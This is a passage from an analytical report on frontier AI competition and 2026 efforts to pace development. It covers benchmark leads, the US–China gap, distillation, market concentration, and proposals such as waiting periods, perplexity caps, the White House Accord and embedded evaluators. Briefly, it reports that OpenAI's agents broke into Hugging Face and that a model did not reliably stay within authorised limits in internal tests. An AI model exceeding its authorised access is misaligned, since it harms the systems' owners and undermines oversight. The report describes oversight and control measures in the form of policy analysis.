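The shared pre-training project has fewer protections against its host. Its ban on selling products would limit its commercial power, but a government that seized it would mainly want the models. The project would also train AI agents to do AI research, so a government could use them to make further progress while downstream companies waited for the next model. Davidson's plan would need something like Forethought's divided control to prevent this.

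Outside rivals are a problem for both Forethought's plan and Davidson's project. Under Forethought's plan, countries that neither built their own large models nor attacked members would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade with the project. China could buy shares, but it would have to give up its own frontier development while the United States held a majority. The Soviet Union rejected a similar position in 1946. If China refused, Forethought thinks it might race, steal the models or attack the data centres. Davidson's project would end the race only among western companies.

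Democracies left out of the project could try to build what Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI". Airbus prevented an American monopoly, but it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, almost three decades after its first aircraft entered service. A rival AI project would have to catch up much faster, or persuade the leader to negotiate before it had caught up.

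## Whether the AI market is concentrating or spreading out

If nobody negotiates a treaty or a jointly owned project, the market will determine how many labs stay at the frontier and how far apart they are. The outcome would also affect any later agreement, because a pact among three equal labs gives its members different incentives from a pact between one leader and two labs that cannot catch up.

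### How often the lead changes hands

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led the index between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for a hundred days.

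These figures make the lead look less secure than it was, because Epoch counts models rather than companies, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. On the scores in Epoch's data, OpenAI led for the whole year from June 2025 except for 23 days in November and December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

Epoch also counts every increase as a new lead, however small. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to 160. But in the data behind Epoch's count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is still ahead by 0.3 points, and the margin of error on each score spans about 11 points.

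The scores themselves are better evidence of a close contest. OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level in June 2026, and the best models from Google and Meta were six or seven points behind. The top score had risen by about 16 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so six or seven points is about five months of progress. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a lab may have a better one that it has not released.

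### How far behind the followers are

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models overlaps with China's lag behind the United States. Epoch has measured both gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking tasks.

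| Gap | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
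| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend. The gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, but AISI warns that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in AISI's tests, was significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot says Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, is comparable to the best American models, but an analyst interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint American and British assessment that puts it about six months behind in hacking.

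Some comparisons make the gap look much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, a 39-point gap means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but it measures which answers people like, and is weak evidence of which model could do difficult research.

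The gap may have widened since October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The company had recently changed its method, which slightly hurt Chinese models. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say that the Chinese lab Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, and that Moonshot's may not arrive until mid-2027. Such delays can widen a lead even if the leader does not speed up.

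### The cost of staying at the frontier

Training costs are the most obvious force pushing the AI market towards monopoly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Most of a lab's computing budget goes on experiments, so a newcomer that could afford one large training run would still have far too little money for a frontier research programme. Frontier labs will soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected five American technology companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major companies.

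Control of chips adds to American firms' advantage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Chinese labs have partly avoided American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, but since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for large amounts of such computing power. Moonshot trains its models mainly on chips rented overseas and, according to The Business Times, could not replace those chips with ones in China.

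Export controls can reduce the number of countries at the frontier without reducing the number of American labs. Having the most chips also does not guarantee a company the lead. Google controlled more AI computing power than anyone else in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but OpenAI ranked higher on Epoch's index.

### When AI does the research

Two labs that improve at the same steady pace stay the same distance apart. Recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between them, because each better model would speed up research on the next one. Suppose a lab's models initially improve by 16 points a year on Epoch's index, and its research speed doubles with every 16 points they gain. A lab that starts three months before an identical rival is about 4 points ahead when the rival starts. Nine months later it is 10 points ahead, and after another three months, 19 points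 ahead, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The rival in this example reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, but the advantage that those three months bring grows over time. The lag would lengthen if the leader used its better models to win more customers and buy more chips, or kept them private so that rivals had nothing to copy. Both labs would speed up less if they ran short of computing power for experiments.

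The evidence on whether this has begun is mixed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

Both findings can be true. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to take over at least half the work to double the speed this way. At 90%, research could be up to ten times as fast. The real effect could be larger than 1.35, since Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, since Claude's work takes time and people have to check it. Most of the gain comes only when people do little of the work, so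 the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence against rapid acceleration later.

In April, Epoch thought that AI was perhaps speeding up research noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to change within a few years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that if AI research accelerates sharply by 2027 or 2028, the United States will benefit from having far more chips, but that if this happens in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese labs from evading export controls and copying American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with those labs. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, objects that imagining one firm developing AGI is misleading, even if progress is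 rapid.

### How rivals catch up

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives every other developer a model to build on and can't take it back. Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model was also less capable. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Epoch cautions that OpenRouter data can mislead, since most Claude users probably use it elsewhere.

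Cheap rivals reduce the income that leading labs can spend on their next models, but the rivals earn little themselves. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A company can also stop publishing its weights when it has more to lose. Epoch notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed models and that Meta has wavered between open and closed ones.

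Developers can also copy a closed model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

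By another estimate, copying is a large part of why China remains close. 80,000 Hours puts China about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times its computing power. Heffernan reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that China makes up roughly half of it through distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected copying by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation.

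If the calculation is right, American labs could roughly double their lead by stopping distillation. Z.ai's delay may be an early sign of this, since one of the unnamed sources blames it partly on better safeguards against copying. Still, distillation mainly helps a follower catch up. To get ahead, the follower needs better ideas of its own or more computing power. The leader can also speed up its followers without meaning to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

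Ideas spread even without copying. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, including when they move from smaller labs to larger ones. Epoch calculates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Job changes therefore keep secrets from lasting, but they may not help the followers more than the leaders.

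New entrants make it harder for one lab to shut out all the others. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading labs with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns at the top. If Z.ai and Moonshot fall behind, another Chinese lab may take their place. But a chip shortage could hold back all of them at once, in which case their number would make little difference.

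State support helps Chinese AI companies, but less so at the frontier. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan described national programmes that aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government. He also said that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, lack chips and capital. The programmes create customers for many AI companies but do not give any of them the computing power to lead.

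### Stakes and takeovers

Companies can become more closely tied even if the number of labs doesn't fall. Several investments and takeovers in 2025 and 2026 joined AI labs to their suppliers or customers, and some also gave one company a stake in a rival.

| Deal | What it joins | Does it join rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | A lab with a supplier of computing power that also sells its models | Partly, since Microsoft develops its own models too |
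| Amazon's stake in Anthropic | A lab with a supplier of chips and computing power | Only slightly, since Amazon's own models are not at the frontier |
| Google's stake in Anthropic | A lab with another supplier of chips and computing power | Yes, since Google's Gemini competes with Claude |
| Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | A chip maker with the main website for sharing open-weight models | No |
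| SpaceX's purchase of Cursor | The owner of the AI lab xAI with a coding tool that uses several labs' models | Mostly a lab with a customer |

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which gave Microsoft an interest in two rival labs. A small stake in a rival only slightly weakens the reason to compete. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic and took $1 billion of profit away from it, Google would lose about $100 million through its shares but still gain about $900 million overall.

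Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, because people who download open-weight models need chips to run them. The purchase may help open-weight developers, even though it gives one powerful supplier control over how they distribute their models.

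SpaceX's purchase of Cursor led OpenAI to announce in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date. Takeovers like this can divide the market if labs no longer want to supply a company that a rival owns. A lab without its own coding tool or cloud service might then find it harder to reach customers.

None of these deals merged two frontier labs. That fits the merger paradox, in which two merging firms often earn less together than apart, but there are simpler explanations. Investors have been willing to finance several labs, and a company can get a partner's chips or customers without buying a rival.

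### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all its customers more cheaply than two or more firms could. Frontier AI has one feature of such a market. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so two labs that train similar models each pay for much the same thing. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies for this kind of reason.

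*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) applies the economics of scale to frontier models. In an article for INET, an economics research institute, Korinek describes fierce competition among technology giants and start-ups but warns that the market could become winner-take-all. The high cost of computing power and the need for vast amounts of data could leave very few firms. The market might also tip, with one firm's lead attracting so many customers that its rivals cannot recover.

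Korinek and Vipra also expect labs to have growing reasons to combine with their suppliers and with companies that sell AI products, according to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*. The Cursor deal fits this prediction well. Such combinations may not lead to monopoly, since several large groups could each own a lab, a cloud service and a set of products.

A later Progress.org summary of their paper, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, argues that some of their own evidence points the other way. They describe prices close to those of Bertrand competition, in which firms with similar products undercut each other until little profit is left. They also describe an entrant that reached the top ranks in 17 months. Neither is likely in a market that a single firm already dominates.

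But low prices can also drive firms out. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a frontier model, and the labs together earn $24 billion from customers after the cost of serving them. Three equal labs get $8 billion each and lose $2 billion. If one closes, the other two get $12 billion each and make a profit. If earnings after serving costs then grow to $60 billion while training costs rise to $20 billion, three labs can break even. The number of labs that can survive therefore depends on whether revenue after serving costs grows faster than the cost of training.

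Epoch says research costs are the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. Investors may therefore be keeping more labs in business than customers would pay for, and some labs could disappear if investors stopped funding them. For now, the market looks more like an oligopoly than a natural monopoly. A few American companies lead, within months of each other, followed by a larger group of mostly Chinese developers.

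### When a gap becomes too wide

An agreement loses its protection when a follower can no longer respond to a breach before the leader makes its advantage permanent. No fixed lead in months marks that point. GPT-4 led for almost a year, and its rivals still caught up.

A rough way to tell whether the leader can be deterred from breaking a pact is to add the follower's lag to the time it needs to detect a breach, then compare the total with the time the leader needs to win for good. Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind and would take three months to discover that an American lab had broken the pact. It could reach where the American lab had been at the breach about ten months later. If the leader needs 18 months to make its lead permanent, the threat of a renewed race may still deter it. If AI research cuts those 18 months to nine, ten months is too long. In practice, even a shorter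 total might be too long, because reaching the leader's old position might not be enough to constrain it. The follower may also abandon the pact first, like the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

By this test, the gaps of 2026 look small enough for a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic, unless one of them has an unreleased model far ahead of the other's. A pact between the United States and China is less certain because it depends on how soon AI begins to accelerate research. Export controls and measures against copying would give American labs more time to slow down safely. But if these measures left Chinese labs too far behind to retaliate, American labs would lose one of their main reasons to keep the agreement.

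## Attempts in 2026 to agree on restraint

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were so evenly matched that a pact between them to slow down might have held without outside enforcement. Leaders of both companies said repeatedly that year that AI development should slow down. One can judge how close they came to an agreement by what each step limits, whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what a developer would lose by breaking it.

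| Step | What it limits | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a defector loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July) | Nothing; the signatories want tools for setting limits | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators (from September) | Nothing, but they can see a lab's work | Labs that invite them | The evaluators | Public trust |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Perhaps the release of models that fail its tests | Its members | The authority and the auditors it certifies | Undecided |
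| US–China dialogue (September) | Nothing yet | Neither country | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House Accord (29 September) | Unsafe conduct, but not speed | Six companies | Each company's own staff, board and chosen auditor | Public trust and goodwill in Washington |
| OpenAI's proposed common limit (November) | How capable models may become | Labs that agree to it | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule (November) | One training run, and the early use of new models in research | Anthropic | Anthropic | Public trust |
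| Anthropic's proposed waiting period (November) | The use of new models in research for 60 to 90 days | American frontier labs | A government agency | Undecided |

### From a pause pledge to a letter

Anthropic had promised to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

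The new policy is easier to keep but less useful as the basis for a pact. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it must still delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. But in June it was level with OpenAI, so the duty to delay might not have applied when the race was closest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has such a lead.

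On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A software developer argues on the blog Tech Trenches that a pledge to slow down only if every rival does the same never has to be kept, because one rival will always refuse. That may be too harsh, since in a prisoner's dilemma it is more sensible to promise to slow down if the others do than to promise to slow down regardless. But such a conditional promise requires each lab to have a way to find out what the others are doing, and in June the labs had none.

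In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked for less than the title suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes them as asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing. A company could endorse this without agreeing to slow down at any particular time. Still, a lab with hundreds of employees who want pacing might find it harder to break a future pact in secret.

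Days before the letter, nearly every major technology company had signed another letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, OpenAI signed after a short delay and Anthropic did not sign. Someone who favours both open models and pacing would have to explain how a pact could restrain developers who can download a near-frontier model.

### The September endorsements

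Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with much the same access as its employees. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the call for a slowdown. But The Straits Times reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings irresponsible, Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes", and the head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the largest American labs of forming a cartel.

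A lab could take only the first of Amodei's three steps by itself, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The endorsements did not commit anyone to a slower pace. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

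A review by METR shows what outsiders can learn inside a lab. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between 12 August and 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is consistent with METR's range.

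So Anthropic had been speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. This is consistent with his view that one lab cannot set the pace alone, but it also shows that an endorsement is weak evidence of a lab's behaviour. METR saw a lot, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rival checking whether Anthropic was keeping a pact would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the data behind it.

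### A standards body without the government

The plan for a standards body grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. Stan reports that the original plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then decided to go ahead alone. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

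Losing the government's backing matters more than the FINRA comparison suggests. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses much of its business. No such law applies to AI labs, so a lab that left the authority could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or cloud companies refused to deal with it.

Testing models before release would also miss a lab's secret use of an unreleased model for research, the most important breach for a pacing pact to catch. The authority could close this gap by testing models when a lab first uses them internally, but labs would then have to show the authority their most valuable secrets.

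### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous capabilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

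Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that applies its own standards, and its rivals will struggle to tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

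The Accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan's model of three racing labs implies that the Accord will not slow the race.

On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

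| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls on their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. But a company can meet all four with a weak auditor and low standards, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

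The Accord's promise to meet regularly and develop common standards may be its most useful part for a future pact. In experimental markets, groups of four sustained agreements far better when they could talk, even though their promises were not binding. So far, the signatories have agreed to talk about safety controls but not about the pace of AI development.

### What the labs did meanwhile

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Kahn (2026) reported in a Fortune newsletter. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

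Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

Other models came out on schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) records that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis had supported the call for a slowdown, but Google did not visibly slow down while OpenAI was dealing with its safety problems.

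These releases show that the labs still competed for customers as before, but they do not prove that the endorsements were insincere. A lab that releases a model in October has usually finished most of the work months earlier, so the effects of a decision made in September might not appear until the next year. A lab might behave this way if it wanted to slow dangerous research while earning money from existing models, or if it had no intention of slowing down.

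OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence, because the company gave something up. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, and a company that fears lawsuits, new regulation or another break-in has reason to pause whatever its rivals do.

### A limit on how capable models may become

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for a common limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for checking a model's written reasoning.

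Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores on its internal computer code. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.70.

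Unlike a cap on computing power, a cap on perplexity would catch progress from better algorithms if they improved prediction, but it would miss other advances. Pachocki acknowledges that training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time, which may have distorted the comparison.

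Checking the limit would be difficult too. Labs use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so most of their scores are not comparable. Microsoft supported the proposal by publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It could compare this directly with OpenAI's scores only because it used the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. A lab could also hide progress by reporting a worse score than it had achieved, so independent evaluators would have to run the test.

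Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He suggests that securities law may have prevented this, because the company had just gone public and had to limit what it said until 14 December.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. He also did not say exactly which milestone would allow developers to go further, or who would verify that they had reached it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were no more specific on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which society could relax as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

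Altman and Brockman identified the main obstacle to a pact when they wrote that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. When OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores, rivals learn more about its position, which disadvantages the company somewhat, but OpenAI learns nothing about them unless they publish theirs.

### A delay that outsiders cannot check

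On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

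Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If the measures work, they will have some value even if no other lab slows down.

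As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar problem, since Anthropic draws the line between safety research and capability research, and much of the work can serve both.

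But Anthropic's S-1 offers some evidence of the delay. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Because a false statement in such a filing can have serious legal consequences, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. Securities law does not, however, require Anthropic to wait until January or to tell its rivals if it starts early.

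Embedded evaluators could provide a better check. Amodei suggests they could judge whether research falls under the exemption, and he agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Under a pact, the evaluators would also need permission to tell other labs about any breach they found.

It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not panic, but the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

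### From a voluntary wait to a legal one

Amodei wants Congress to turn the 14-day experiment into a law for every frontier lab. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helps to build the next one, so that self-improvement does not outpace human understanding.

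A legal waiting period would apply to all American labs, so Anthropic would no longer fall behind OpenAI by waiting. An agency would still have to find out what each lab was doing with its unreleased models. Amodei's other proposals include mandatory testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, which would help with this. He also wants the government to be able to block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk.

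But he has not yet named a bill or a sponsor for the waiting period. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much narrower. Tech Trenches reports that it allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under that standard, a lab could have used a new model to speed up its research without risking a court order unless such harm was imminent.

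### Whether slowing at home is enough

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting period but thinks it would gain too little time. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how far Amodei's measures would delay two milestones. The estimates assume that labs observe each waiting period throughout the transition to highly capable AI.

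| Waiting period after each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone is delayed more, presumably because AI does more of the research by then, so waiting for a better model causes a longer delay. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimates for the legal waiting period also generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

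The six-week delay in pretraining has a much smaller effect in the same model, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use the better methods in the delayed run.

Amodei, by contrast, calls the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks may be enough for a lab to lose its lead to a rival, yet make almost no difference to when the world has to deal with dangerous AI.

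Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

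Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He would use export controls to slow China and give American labs more room for caution. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

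The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how long safety research needs. If a few extra months are enough, American labs could use their existing lead to slow down without China's consent. If the work takes many years, the United States would at some point have to relax a purely American law or let China overtake it. Lifland's group has suggested that it may still be good to start with domestic regulation, which could at least give the United States practice in enforcing limits before negotiating them with China.

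### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi took a first step in September. After their summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the talks simply an AI dialogue.

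If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, the United States could use an incident channel to explain that the break-in was an accident before China treated it as an attack. But the channel depends on each government choosing to report, and neither has to disclose what its labs are training.

By the end of November, the dialogue had not produced a public agreement on pace. Amodei praised the White House for setting up the hotline and encouraging further cooperation, which are steps towards coordination but do not limit any lab. On 1 December Lifland was still saying that the United States should try to negotiate a slowdown deal.

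### Restraint without a pacing pact

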